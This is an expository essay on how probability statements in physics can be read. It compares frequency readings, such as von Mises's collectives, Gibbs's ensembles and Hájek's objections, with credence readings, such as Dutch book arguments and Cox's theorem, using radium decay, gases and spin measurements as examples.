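# Frequency or credence: how to read probability in physics

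## What a probability statement in physics claims

The interpretation of probability is the part of philosophy concerned with what probability statements mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Physics supplies some of its hardest cases. Physicists calculate probabilities precisely and test them against enormous amounts of data, yet they do not agree on what the numbers describe. Consider three examples:

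- A nucleus of radium-226 has a probability of about 0.04% of decaying within a year.
- A gas released into a box will almost certainly fill it.
- A spin prepared up along one axis has probability 1/2 of turning out up along a perpendicular axis. (Spin is a property of particles such as electrons. A measurement of an electron's spin along any axis has only two possible results, up and down.)

Each of these might be about a collection of similar systems, about what someone should expect, or about the single nucleus, box or particle. Radium's half-life is about 1,600 years, so roughly 430 out of a million nuclei will decay in the first year. On the frequency reading, or frequentism, the probability is the proportion of cases with a given outcome in some actual or hypothetical collection. A physicist who speaks of the probability for "this nucleus" is then talking loosely about the collection.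 On the credence reading, also called Bayesian or epistemic, the probability is how strongly a rational person should or does expect the decay. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.0004 would think forty cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the nucleus decays within the year. On a third reading, the probability is a chance, a physical feature of this one nucleus, which it would have even if no other radium existed and nobody had ever thought about it.

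In most laboratory work, it makes no difference whether a physicist reads a probability as a frequency or a credence, because the number is the same. The distinction matters when two people know different things about the same system, or when someone asks whether a quantity calculated from probabilities is a property of the system or only of a description of it.

### What the axioms settle

The mathematics is mostly common ground. In 1933 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the axioms that are now standard. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all possible outcomes, and call a set of outcomes an event. A probability function $P$ gives each event a number such that

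1. $P(A) \ge 0$ for every event $A$;
2. $P(\Omega) = 1$;
3. $P(A \cup B) = P(A) + P(B)$ whenever $A$ and $B$ cannot both happen.

To handle infinite sets of outcomes, Kolmogorov extended the addition rule to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events, a step that remains controversial. The axioms let us calculate some probabilities from others. For example, if the probability that the nucleus decays within the year is 0.0004, the probability that it survives the year is 0.9996.

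The starting values have to come from outside the axioms. As Alan Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the axioms fix only that the whole set gets 1 and the empty set gets 0. Length, mass and volume obey the same axioms once the total is scaled to 1. If a box is divided into compartments, for example, their shares of the volume are never negative and sum to one, but that doesn't make them probabilities. Treating volumes as probabilities, as physicists do with gases, requires a further reason.

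*The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) examines two pages on how probability theory applies to experience, in a book with a reputation for philosophical neutrality. Kolmogorov considers a set of conditions that can be repeated without limit and states two principles. Principle A is that, with practical certainty, an event's frequency over many repetitions will be close to its probability. Principle B is that, with practical certainty, an event of very small probability will not occur on a single trial. Kolmogorov uses Principle A to motivate the addition rule, since the number of times either of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate counts.

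This looks like frequentism, although "practical certainty" is a phrase about expectation and Principle B concerns one trial. Principle A even seems to follow from Principle B by the law of large numbers, if a long run of trials counts as one big experiment. Vovk thinks the most likely reason for keeping both is that Principle A offers a way, at least in theory, to measure a probability.

One consequence of the arithmetic deserves its own introduction because so much of the later dispute turns on it. The conditional probability of $H$ given $E$ is $P(H \mid E) = P(H \cap E)/P(E)$, provided $P(E)$ is not zero. Bayes' theorem follows in a line:

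$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose a laboratory has two unlabelled sources of spins. Source X emits spins that are up along the x axis, and source Z emits spins that are up along the perpendicular z axis. A physicist takes one source, assigns probability 1/2 to each possibility, then measures a single spin along x and finds it up. Source X produces that result every time and source Z half the time. The probability that the source is X therefore rises from 1/2 to $\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = 2/3$.

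People disagree about the 1/2 at the start of this calculation, but not about the calculation itself. If a colleague tossed a coin to decide which source to hand over, a frequentist can read the 1/2 as the share of X sources in a long run of such handovers. If the source has been lying on the bench for years, there is no obvious long run, and the 1/2 looks like a prior, a credence held before the new evidence. A strict frequentist will then deny that "the probability that this is source X" means anything.

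### Microstates and quantum states

The gas example belongs to statistical mechanics. In *Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, Roman Frigg and Charlotte Werndl describe the field's aim as accounting for the behaviour of large systems using the laws that govern their small parts and assumptions about probability. A complete classical description of a gas of point-like molecules gives the position and momentum of each molecule, which takes six numbers per molecule. Physicists call this description the microstate and picture it as a single point in phase space, which has six dimensions for every molecule. A macrostate is a set of microstates that look alike on a large scale, such as all those in which the gas is spread evenly. The standard measure of volume in phase space is the Liouville measure. As the molecules move, a region of phase space may stretch and fold, but its volume stays the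 same.

The microstates in which every molecule is in the left half of the box occupy a fraction $(1/2)^N$ of the volume available in the whole box, because each of the $N$ molecules has half the room. In the lecture notes *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, Chakraborty (2026) puts $N$ at about $10^{23}$, so the ratio written as a decimal would begin with about $3 \times 10^{22}$ zeros. The claim that the gas will almost certainly fill the box relies on this ratio, but it also assumes that the motion carries nearly all the starting microstates into the larger region and that volume is a guide to probability.

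The "almost" is needed as a matter of principle, because the laws of motion work equally well in reverse. If a gas has spread from a corner through a box and the velocity of every molecule is then reversed, the gas will retrace its path into that corner. Myrvold (2014), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, traces this reasoning to the decade from 1867 to 1877. The second law of thermodynamics originally ruled such processes out, but James Clerk Maxwell, Josiah Willard Gibbs and Ludwig Boltzmann, the founders of statistical mechanics, all came to accept that they were only improbable.

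Physicists often calculate with an ensemble, a real or imagined collection of similarly prepared systems. They spread imaginary copies of the box over phase space with some density $\rho$, so that $\rho$ times a small volume is the fraction of copies whose microstate lies there. The density can be read as describing frequencies among the copies, or as describing how a person should distribute credence over the microstates that the one real box might be in, and the formulas are the same either way.

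In *Facts, Values and Quanta*, Appleby illustrates the credence reading with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that can follow individual molecules. At first the demon knows only the temperature, pressure and volume of the gas, and calculates a probability of 0.001 that a molecule will hit its shutter during some short interval. Then it learns the position and velocity of every molecule, applies Newton's laws, and finds that a hit is certain. The probability has risen from 0.001 to 1 without any change in the gas.

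A frequentist can answer that the demon has switched collections, from all gases at that temperature and pressure to those with exactly these molecular positions and velocities. A believer in chance has a harder time answering, because in a deterministic world the chance of a hit seems to have been 1 all along. Jenann Ismael, in *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009), quotes the philosopher Karl Popper as saying that determinists turn to a subjective reading because they can hardly accept any other. But that reading has a problem too. The gas would spread through the box whatever anyone knew about it, and, as Myrvold points out, the laws of thermodynamics are supposed to be objective physics.

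Quantum theory assigns a system such as the spin a quantum state, and the Born rule turns that state into probabilities for the outcomes of measurements. For a spin prepared up along one axis, the probability of finding it up along an axis at an angle $\theta$ to the first is $\cos^2(\theta/2)$, which is 1 at $\theta = 0$ and 1/2 at a right angle. The standard theory has nothing corresponding to the demon's list of positions and velocities, so no extra information about the spin would improve on 1/2. The physicist David Mermin, in *Making better sense of quantum mechanics* (2018), calls quantum mechanics the first physical theory in which probability is explicitly not a way of coping with ignorance of values that already exist.

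According to Ismael, physics textbooks usually count only quantum probabilities as part of a theory's objective content. This fits the natural reading of the gas probability as a credence and the spin probability as a chance. Mermin argues that quantum probabilities are personal judgments too. That view is coherent, because a person can have a credence about a result that is not yet settled as easily as about one that is merely hidden. Indeterminism alone therefore does not establish that the 1/2 is a chance.

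### Two contrasts and a choice of method

A probability is epistemic if it concerns what to expect, and physical if it concerns how things are in the world apart from anyone's expectations. It is subjective if two people with the same information may assign different values without either being wrong, and objective if they may not. These two distinctions are easy to confuse, and an example in Appleby's *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* helps to separate them. Alice buys one ticket in a lottery of a million and wins. It is a fact that she won, and it is also true that she could not reasonably have expected to win. The second claim is epistemic because it is about reasonable expectation, but it is also objective, since Alice could not have made it false by feeling lucky.

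Pierre-Simon Laplace's view was epistemic but objective in this sense. So is the view of objective Bayesians, who think the evidence largely determines what a rational person's credences should be. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti was a subjectivist. He thought rationality required only that a person's credences obey the probability calculus and respond to evidence by Bayes' theorem.

Published definitions often blur the distinction between objective and subjective probability. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) divides theories of probability into epistemic ones, about subjective degrees of belief, and physical ones, about objective chances, but Laplace's view fits neither description. Chakraborty calls a view objectivist if it treats probabilities as facts about the world or about logic, which could group Laplace with the frequentists. The philosopher Donald Gillies has a stricter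 definition, on which a probability is objective only if it is a feature of the material world independent of human knowledge. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) accepts Gillies's definition but adds that whether someone classes a system as probabilistic or deterministic still depends on what that person knows. The demon and its shutter illustrate this dependence.

The choice of statistical method is separate from the question of what a probability statement claims. In the early twentieth century Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the significance tests and confidence intervals that fill most textbooks, largely to avoid the priors that Bayesian inference requires. The frequency reading gave them a motive, because a frequentist would like to measure a probability from data as one measures a length with a ruler. Still, Appleby deliberately and sensibly avoids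 calling these methods "frequentist". A physicist may believe that radium nuclei have physical chances of decay and yet estimate the half-life with a prior and Bayes' theorem, and someone who takes every probability to be a credence may run a significance test as a quick check.

### How physicists came to use both readings

Mermin and Appleby both describe the typical physicist as a frequentist. Both advocate the credence reading and so are not neutral, but Chakraborty, who does not advocate it, also calls frequentism the most common objective formulation in physics. In practice, usage is less consistent. Richard Tolman's textbook *The Principles of Statistical Mechanics* (1938) begins by presenting the theory as a way to make reasonable predictions from incomplete knowledge of a system's initial state. Yet the book's calculations use what Tolman calls representative ensembles, imagined collections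 of systems that stand in for the real one. This habit persists in Chakraborty's notes, which attribute the need for probability to "our detailed microscopic ignorance", then explain what probability means by listing the rival schools before moving on to the mathematics.

On a charitable reading of Tolman, a physicist's knowledge of a gas defines a collection of all the systems that fit that knowledge, and the physicist uses the frequencies in that collection to form expectations about the particular gas. But this last step requires a further principle, that credence in a single case should match the frequency in a suitable collection. The physicist cannot derive this principle by counting systems in the collection.

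Laplace, who thought the world deterministic, treated probability as a way of reasoning from limited information, and Maxwell still described the calculus of probabilities as a kind of logic. Opinion moved to frequencies towards the end of the nineteenth century. Myrvold suggests this may have been because determinism seemed to leave no room for chances in single cases, while Appleby puts more weight on the appeal of a probability that exists in the world like a mass or a length. The frequency view, which Richard von Mises worked out most fully, became so dominant that when Popper proposed single-case physical probabilities in the 1950s, he believed the idea was new. A minority kept the older conception, including Edwin Jaynes, who from 1957 recast statistical mechanics as inference from incomplete information. Around 2002 Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack extended the credence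 reading to quantum theory. Their work led to QBism, the view that a quantum state is one agent's personal credences about the results of that agent's own actions. In *Properties of the frequency operator do not imply the quantum probability postulate*, Caves and Schack call the programme of defining probabilities by frequencies "bankrupt". They take the probability of a single trial as basic and derive the behaviour of frequencies from it.

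## Probability as frequency in an ensemble

The frequentism that Caves and Schack call bankrupt has two main forms. In one, finite frequentism, the probability of an attribute A in a finite collection B, called the reference class, is the share of B's actual members that have A (Hájek 2010, *Mises redux-redux*).

Hypothetical frequentism defines probability using possible cases as well as actual ones. Hájek, in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, interprets it as the claim that the probability of A is $p$ if and only if As would have a limiting relative frequency of $p$ in an infinite sequence of Bs, if there were one. If $n_A$ of the first $n$ Bs are As, this means that $n_A/n$ eventually comes within any margin of $p$, however small, and stays there.

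### Von Mises's collectives

In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises treats probability theory as a description of mass phenomena, such as games of chance or deaths in a large population. The theory's basic object is the collective (German *Kollektiv*), an infinite sequence of results that satisfies two conditions.

The convergence condition is that each possible result has a limiting frequency, which is its probability within that collective. Experience suggests this condition, since the share of sixes settles down in a long series of die throws. Von Mises answers the objection that real series are finite by pointing out that geometry works with infinite straight lines, although real ones are finite too.

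The randomness condition excludes sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... The ones in this sequence have a limiting frequency of 1/2, but a gambler who bets on a one after every zero never loses. A place selection is a rule for keeping or discarding each result based only on its position and the results before it. "Keep whatever follows a zero" is a place selection, and it keeps only ones from the alternating sequence. In a collective, place selections leave the limiting frequencies unchanged, so no gambling system works.

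This condition also supports the rule that if ones have probability $p$, two ones in a row have probability $p^2$. Convergence alone doesn't guarantee this. In the alternating sequence, $p^2$ is 1/4, but two ones never occur together.

Critics asked which place selections count. If every rule counts, some rule will happen to keep only the ones, and no interesting sequence passes the test. Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland answered that for any countable set of place selections (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), there are infinitely many sequences whose frequencies stay the same under every selection in the set. That seems enough in practice, since people can write down only countably many rules.

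Von Mises refuses to assign a probability to a single event. If an actuary follows a large group of healthy 40-year-old men and records who reaches 41, the resulting frequency belongs to the group, and one man's death may belong to several collectives with different frequencies. Von Mises also won't discuss the probability that Napoleon really existed, because no series of repeated observations contains that fact. He notes that people also use "energy" in ways unrelated to physics, and physicists don't adjust their definition to fit. Yap (2022), addressing teachers of statistics, still defends von Mises's maxim "first the collective, then the probability".

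### Gibbs's imaginary copies

A box of gas contains about $10^{23}$ molecules, and the fraction of them that move faster than a given speed is an ordinary frequency in an actual collection. In a 1902 book, Gibbs instead worked with an ensemble, whose members are imaginary copies of the entire gas.

The copies form a cloud of points in phase space with density $\rho$. Each point moves as the laws of mechanics require, and because the motion preserves Liouville volume, the density around any moving point stays constant. If $\rho$ depends only on energy, the cloud as a whole doesn't change at all, which makes it a natural model of equilibrium. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$, Gibbs used what he called the canonical ensemble:

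$$\rho \propto e^{-E/kT}$$

Here $E$ is the energy of a copy and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The physicist averages a quantity over all the copies and expects the one real gas to have roughly the average value. For a simple gas of $10^{23}$ atoms, the typical spread in energy across the ensemble is less than three trillionths of the average, so it hardly matters which copy the real gas resembles.

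On the frequency reading, probabilities for the whole gas are shares of these copies. The difficulty is that nobody can go and count them.

### The case for counting

Experimenters can directly test a probability for spins only by counting outcomes, because no detector displays a probability. Suppose a laboratory prepares spins up along one axis and measures them along another at 45° to the first. The Born rule gives a probability of $\cos^2 22.5°$, about 0.854, for up. If the theory is right, a thousand spins should give about 854 ups, give or take 11, and with a million spins the share of ups should typically come within 0.0004 of the predicted value.

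Louis Vervoort, who defends a modified version of von Mises's view in *A unified interpretation of probability*, emphasizes that experimenters determine every probability in science as a relative frequency, directly or through its consequences. These frequencies don't depend on anyone's opinions. Radium decayed at its present rate before there were people, and two laboratories that follow the same protocol get the same half-life even if their staff disagree about other things. A gas's temperature depends on how its molecules' speeds are distributed, and everyone with a good thermometer measures the same temperature.

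Frequentism also explains why probabilities obey Kolmogorov's three basic axioms, because shares of a collection obey them automatically. (Addition over infinitely many outcomes doesn't come free. Von Mises had to insert it as a further axiom.)

All this is good evidence that frequencies are objective and that probabilities are related to them, but it doesn't show that the two are the same thing. One quantity can be used to measure another without being identical to it, as when people measured temperature by the length of a column of mercury.

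### Hájek's objections

Pruss (2012) is sympathetic to frequentism, but in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments* still considers strong fourteen of Hájek's fifteen arguments against the standard hypothetical view. Some of Hájek's thirty arguments against frequentism apply to only one form of it, and moving from finite to infinite classes replaces one set of problems with another.

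The frequency of an outcome in a finite ensemble is always a rational number. The probability $\cos^2 22.5° = (2+\sqrt{2})/4$ is irrational, so no share of a finite ensemble of spins can equal it. A frequentist might dismiss this objection, since no experiment could distinguish an irrational number from a fraction very close to it.

A related problem is harder to dismiss. Quantum theory assigns a probability to every possible count in a thousand trials, including counts well away from 854. But if those thousand spins are the whole reference class, finite frequentism defines the probability as the observed share, so the two cannot differ. Or suppose that only five nuclei of some artificial isotope ever exist. The share that decays in a given time can be 2/5 or 3/5 but never 1/2, so on this view the isotope has no half-life in the ordinary sense.

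Infinite sequences remove both problems, but their limiting frequencies depend on the order of the results. Hájek imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that shuttles back and forth. In time order, the results repeat the pattern heads, heads, tails, so the limiting frequency of heads is 2/3. Arranged from west to east, the same results alternate between heads and tails, so the limit is 1/2. Vervoort replies that a probability belongs to results in the order in which an experiment produces them, and that a periodic series is deterministic anyway. Von Mises's definition also excludes the series from being a collective, because "keep every third toss" is a place selection that leaves only tails.

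The limiting frequency in an infinite sequence can depend on the order of the outcomes. If an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is rearranged into a repeating pattern of two heads and one tail, every toss still appears exactly once, but the limiting frequency of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The frequentist therefore needs a reason to prefer one order. In a single laboratory, events can be put in the order they happened. But for radium nuclei in distant galaxies, relativity allows the answer to which decayed first to depend on the frame of reference.

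The ensemble also includes trials that never happen. An endless series of radium decays, for example, would need more radium than the observable universe contains. Hájek objects that a theory which appeals to such a series is no longer empiricist, although contact with experience was frequentism's main attraction. Vervoort answers that similar appeals are common in physics. Textbooks define the electric field at a point as the force per unit charge that a small test charge would feel there, and physicists accept this definition even when no test charge is present.

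The comparison is fair up to a point. Given the other charges, the laws of electromagnetism fix the force that would act on the missing one. But if spin measurements are indeterministic, nothing fixes the results of measurements that no one makes. The laws even permit an infinite series in which every result is up. We can't dismiss such a series by saying it has probability zero, because probability is what we are trying to define. Von Mises pointed out that we have to choose a measure before we can call such sequences a set of measure zero, and that there are innumerable ways to choose one. He preferred to assume outright that the limiting frequency exists. This assumption has enormous support as a hypothesis about the behavior of long finite series, but it remains unclear what would make it true of an infinite series that doesn't exist.

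Both forms of frequentism face the reference class problem. In *Finite Frequentism in a Big World*, the philosopher Nick Tosh illustrates it with Joe, an obese white male smoker who wants to know his chance of getting cancer. The rate among obese white male smokers is a better guide for Joe than the rate among all smokers, and a narrower class might be better still. But if the class keeps narrowing, eventually only Joe is left, and the frequency is 0 or 1. Von Mises accepts that there are many classes and many probabilities, which is consistent but doesn't tell Joe which one to use. Radium is an easier case, because physicists know of no property that distinguishes the nuclei about to decay. The problem is as bad for a gas as for Joe, because Maxwell's demon can keep narrowing the class until every frequency is 0 or 1.

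Joe also illustrates the problem of the single case. Frequencies are enough for an insurance company with a million customers, but Joe has only one life. Vervoort follows von Mises in seeing no relevant difference between one die and one atom. On this view, saying that an atom has a probability of decaying is a metaphor for what happens in a large collection. Many physicists would find that hard to accept, because quantum theory assigns a state to the individual atom. The frequentist can advise Joe to match his expectations to the frequency in his class, but that is the same extra principle that Tolman's method needed, and it doesn't follow from counting cases.

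The single-case problem is acute for Gibbs's ensemble. The physicist chooses $\rho$, and with it the frequencies among the copies, so we need a reason to expect a real gas to conform to them. The ensemble might idealise a series of laboratory preparations of the same gas, but experimenters only check a few large-scale quantities, and many different densities would agree on those. It also helps that nearly all the copies behave alike, but "nearly all" is measured by $\rho$, and another density could concentrate on the exceptions. Some physicists instead use averages over a long time in the one real system, which requires assumptions about its dynamics.

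Von Mises had an indirect answer in a similar case. When he wrote, no one had measured the speeds of individual gas molecules and counted how many fell in each range. Physicists assumed a distribution and tested its consequences. Gibbs's densities have passed tests of this kind very well. But someone who reads $\rho$ as a distribution of credence derives the same consequences, so the tests aren't evidence for the frequency reading over the credence reading.

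### Repeatable conditions and a stated precision

Vervoort tries to repair frequentism by specifying the conditions that produce a series of results. Every probabilistic experiment has a test object (such as a die), an initiating part that starts each trial (the hand that throws the die), and a probing part that registers the result (the table it lands on). A player who puts glue on the table or always sets the die down ace up changes the probabilities without altering the die. For a nucleus that decays unobserved, the surroundings take the place of the hand and table, and strong heating or irradiation might change its probability of decay. Vervoort attaches probabilities to the whole arrangement, which he calls a ρ-system after the usual symbol for a probability density.

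Two definitions follow. An arrangement shows frequency stabilisation with precision $\delta$ if

1. it is possible to repeat the experiment under the same conditions $n$ times, where $n$ is large enough for $\delta$; and
2. as $n$ grows, the share of each outcome settles to within $\delta$ of a constant.

The outcomes of an arrangement have probabilities only if the arrangement passes this test. The probability of an outcome is then the fraction of trials in a sufficiently long series that give that outcome, stated with precision $\delta$. Typically $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many trials.

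Some familiar "probabilities" fail the test. The number of cars parked in a street varies unpredictably, but a new shop can shift the pattern before anyone has gathered a long enough series. Vervoort calls the resulting ratios quasi-probabilities. Weather statistics barely pass, if $\delta$ is generous, because the climate changes slowly. In the laboratory, finding conditions that pass can take most of the effort. Small oil droplets can "walk" across a vibrating film of oil, and physicists have measured how often a droplet visits each region. They get stable frequencies only for narrow ranges of vibration, droplet size and viscosity. Outside those ranges, the droplet moves erratically or merges with the film.

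Attention to initiating conditions helps with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle from 1888 that asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Picking two random points on the circumference gives 1/3, picking a random distance from the centre gives 1/2, and picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. (Vervoort's text has "shorter", but these are the answers for longer chords.) According to Vervoort, these are three different experiments, and the question doesn't specify which one is meant.

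The order problem mostly disappears because the total share in a finite list is the same in any order. Vervoort also reasonably answers the complaint about irrational numbers. A measured share of 0.854 with a precision of 0.001 agrees with $\cos^2 22.5°$, and we expect no more than such agreement when we measure a length or voltage.

Vervoort's definition doesn't give the single exact number in the Born rule, because two long series with shares of 0.8532 and 0.8539 give two slightly different values for the probability. To recover a single value, Vervoort lets $\delta$ go to zero and $n$ to infinity, which brings back von Mises's limit and the trials that never happen. A finite $n$ also can't guarantee the stated precision. With a thousand spins at 45°, about 7% of series would miss the Born value by more than 0.02. "Large enough for $\delta$" therefore means large enough to make a miss improbable,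 so the definition of probability contains a probability. The law of large numbers can't remove it, because the theorem's premises and conclusion also contain probabilities.

Without von Mises's randomness condition, there is also no guarantee that separate trials are independent. Vervoort considers the condition superfluous because convergence is enough to derive Kolmogorov's axioms, but those axioms don't imply independence. In the repeating sequence heads, heads, tails, the frequency of heads converges to 2/3, yet two heads in a row occur at 1/3 of the positions, where independence would require 4/9. Vervoort suggests unpredictability as an extra requirement for genuine randomness but doesn't include it in the two definitions. Without some such condition, the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule has no general justification.

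The partition into object, initiating and probing parts improves the treatment of the reference class, because it specifies exactly what a probability is relative to. Suppose Bob is at a stop where one bus passes every hour, and puts the probability of catching one in the next five minutes at 5/60. Alice, who can see the bus approaching from where she stands on a tower, puts it close to 1. According to Vervoort, they are both right, about different arrangements. But if Alice phones Bob, he should obviously switch to her number, and the two definitions don't imply this. They don't help Joe choose a class either. Vervoort doesn't claim to supply a probability for single cases and argues that science can do without one.

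### Tosh's duplicates

Tosh goes in the opposite direction and defends finite frequentism, the version with almost no supporters, as a theory of single-case chance. These chances would interest even a being who knew the whole past and all the laws of physics. To solve the reference class problem, Tosh puts two systems in the same class if and only if their past light cones match in every qualitative detail. The past light cone of an event is the region of space and time from which something travelling no faster than light could have reached it. A nucleus's chance of decaying in the next hour is then the fraction of all actual nuclei with exactly its past that decay within an hour.

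This rules out the question "why not a little narrower?", since no fact about the past could narrow the class further. It also explains why a chance should guide credence. Suppose Joe knows that 43% of the people in his class will get cancer. They have all had exactly the same life so far and have exactly the same evidence, so Joe can't have any reason to think himself luckier than the rest. His only sensible credence seems to be 0.43.

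On this view, any chance strictly between 0 and 1 requires perfect duplicates. If Joe has a 43% chance of cancer, there must be other Joes elsewhere in the universe, each with a matching past that stretches back as far as light could have travelled. Tosh argues that this is consistent with what scientists know, because the universe may be far larger than the part we can observe. But if there are infinitely many duplicates, the chance is either undefined or equal to 0 or 1. Tosh also accepts that irrational chances don't exist. The Born rule would then be strictly false at 45° and at most other angles, though a large enough class of duplicates could make the error too small to detect.

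Tosh's theory also gives up much of the case for defining probability by counting. When a laboratory measures a thousand spins one after another, each measurement has a different past, because that past includes the earlier measurements. Each therefore belongs to a different reference class, whose other members are extremely far away. The fraction of spin-up results in the laboratory is then at best indirect evidence about the chances, and connecting the two requires a theory of confirmation, which Tosh offers. The philosopher Simon Saunders has proposed a finite frequentism for quantum theory in which the collection lies within the quantum state, so it doesn't depend on distant copies of the laboratory.

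## Probability as rational credence

A credence can concern a single nucleus, so the credence reading doesn't need distant duplicates or endless trials. But it does have to explain why degrees of belief should obey Kolmogorov's axioms, since real people's often don't. Nothing obvious prevents someone from being 60% sure that a nucleus will decay this year and also 60% sure that it won't.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

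The best-known argument is about betting. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in the 1920s, and de Finetti developed it. A person's credence in A is the price at which they would be equally happy to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. *Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments* (Caves, Fuchs and Schack, 2002) derives the rules of probability from this definition.

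Suppose a gambler is willing to buy or sell, for $0.60 each, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and a ticket that pays $1 if A is false. A bookmaker sells the gambler both for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so the gambler loses $0.20 whatever happens. If the prices were $0.40 each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the gambler for $0.80 and collect $1, and the gambler would again lose $0.20. The gambler avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and credences that permit one are incoherent.

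The rule for conditional probability takes three bets. Return to the unlabelled source of spins, which is either X (always up along the x axis) or Z (up half the time). The gambler has credence 0.50 that it is Z, and credence 0.50 that a spin will be up if it is Z. The credence that the source is Z and the spin is up should then be 0.25, but the gambler puts it at 0.40. The bookmaker sells the gambler a ticket on "Z and up" for $0.40. The bookmaker also buys two things from the gambler: a ticket on "up" for $0.50, with a refund if the source turns out to be X, and half a ticket on Z for $0.25. The gambler's gains and losses are:

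| What happens | "Z and up" ticket | "Up, if Z" ticket | Half ticket on Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source is X | −0.40 | 0 (refunded) | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Source is Z, spin up | +0.60 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Source is Z, spin down | −0.40 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The bookmaker can do this without knowing anything about spins. The loss of $0.15 is the difference between 0.40 and 0.25. But these bets are all made at one time. We need a separate argument for the further principle that the gambler should change their credence in "up" to 0.50 on learning that the source is Z.

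John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse in 1955, that nobody can make a Dutch book from a finite number of bets against a person whose credences obey the axioms. The Dutch book argument needs this result, because without it, obeying the axioms might not protect anyone.

Critics point out that the gambler can refuse to bet. Hájek adds that the same incoherent prices make a sure profit possible, because a gambler who *sells* both tickets at $0.60 collects $1.20 and pays out $1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* concludes, the trouble with incoherence can't be that it leads to losses. Ramsey and de Finetti regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and this version of the argument seems to me better in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a bookmaker.

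The two tickets together are always worth exactly $1, but the gambler values them at a total of $1.20 when pricing them separately.

Even this version assumes that a pair of bets is worth the sum of their separate values, which is reasonable for small stakes but not for someone's life savings. The axioms also require credence 1 in every logical truth, including mathematical theorems that nobody has proved yet. A mathematician who is only half sure of such a theorem hardly seems irrational. Coherence is an ideal that people can approach, like consistency in their other beliefs.

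### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the same rules without mentioning money, an argument that Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, later expanded into a book. Write $b(A \mid C)$ for how plausible A is given C. Cox's main assumptions are:

1. Plausibilities are real numbers.
2. The plausibility of not-A depends only on that of A, so $b(\text{not-}A \mid C) = S(b(A \mid C))$ for some function $S$.
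3. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A, and that of B given A, so $b(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = F(b(B \mid A \text{ and } C),\, b(A \mid C))$ for some function $F$.
4. $F$ and $S$ are smooth (twice differentiable).

According to the theorem, some rescaling then turns the plausibilities into probabilities. For example, a system that reports the square of each probability is equivalent to one that reports the probabilities themselves, because taking square roots recovers them.

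The main step concerns three statements joined by "and". Their joint plausibility can be calculated in two ways, which should agree, so $F(x, F(y,z)) = F(F(x,y), z)$. Multiplication has this property, called associativity. Cox showed that any smooth $F$ that has it for all values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ becomes multiplication when plausibilities are suitably rescaled. The assumption about not-A then leads to the addition rule.

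The weak point is "for all values", because the two ways of building up a plausibility only have to agree for numbers that actual statements have, and a finite set of statements has only finitely many such numbers. Joseph Halpern uses this in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), with a domain of twelve possibilities. In ordinary probability, $\frac{3}{5} \times \frac{5}{19}$ and $\frac{3}{11} \times \frac{11}{19}$ both equal $\frac{3}{19}$. Halpern lowers the first result slightly and leaves the four fractions unchanged. A smooth, increasing $F$ still fits every plausibility in the domain, but no associative $F$ does, and no rescaling turns the system into probability theory.

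*The Cox Theorem* calls Cox's step a logical mistake. Halpern is less critical in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, conceding that Cox had openly assumed the associativity equation for all values in 1946. This is a strong assumption, because associativity and smoothness already give multiplication without any reference to belief. Jeff Paris published a rigorous proof in 1994 that instead requires enough statements for their plausibilities to come arbitrarily close to any three numbers between 0 and 1. No finite domain can satisfy this. One can add imaginary coin tosses to the problem until there are enough statements, but a person then needs beliefs about all the tosses too. For finite models, *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) makes the milder assumption that cases can always be divided more finely.

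Cox's theorem gives a good reason to use probabilities to anyone who already wants a fine numerical scale of belief. Jaynes, who built a whole approach to inference on the theorem, went too far in claiming that anyone who used other rules would violate an almost inescapable requirement of rationality. Someone whose confidence comes in five grades, from "no chance" to "certain", doesn't satisfy the assumptions of any of Halpern's repaired versions of the theorem, and neither does someone who finds two hypotheses impossible to compare. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives Bayes' rule "from consistency" in three lines, but it starts from the product rule, which is the hard part of what Cox set out to prove.

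### Which credences are rational

Neither argument determines which particular credences someone should have. Suppose the unlabelled source has been on the bench for years, and two physicists know the same things about it. One has credence 0.5 that it is X and the other has credence 0.1, and both can be coherent.

De Finetti had no objection to coherent people starting from different credences. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), he identifies probability with a person's actual belief and gives up the search for a uniquely rational one. Ramsey also allowed different starting credences, but he thought some habits of belief better than others because they lead to the truth more often.

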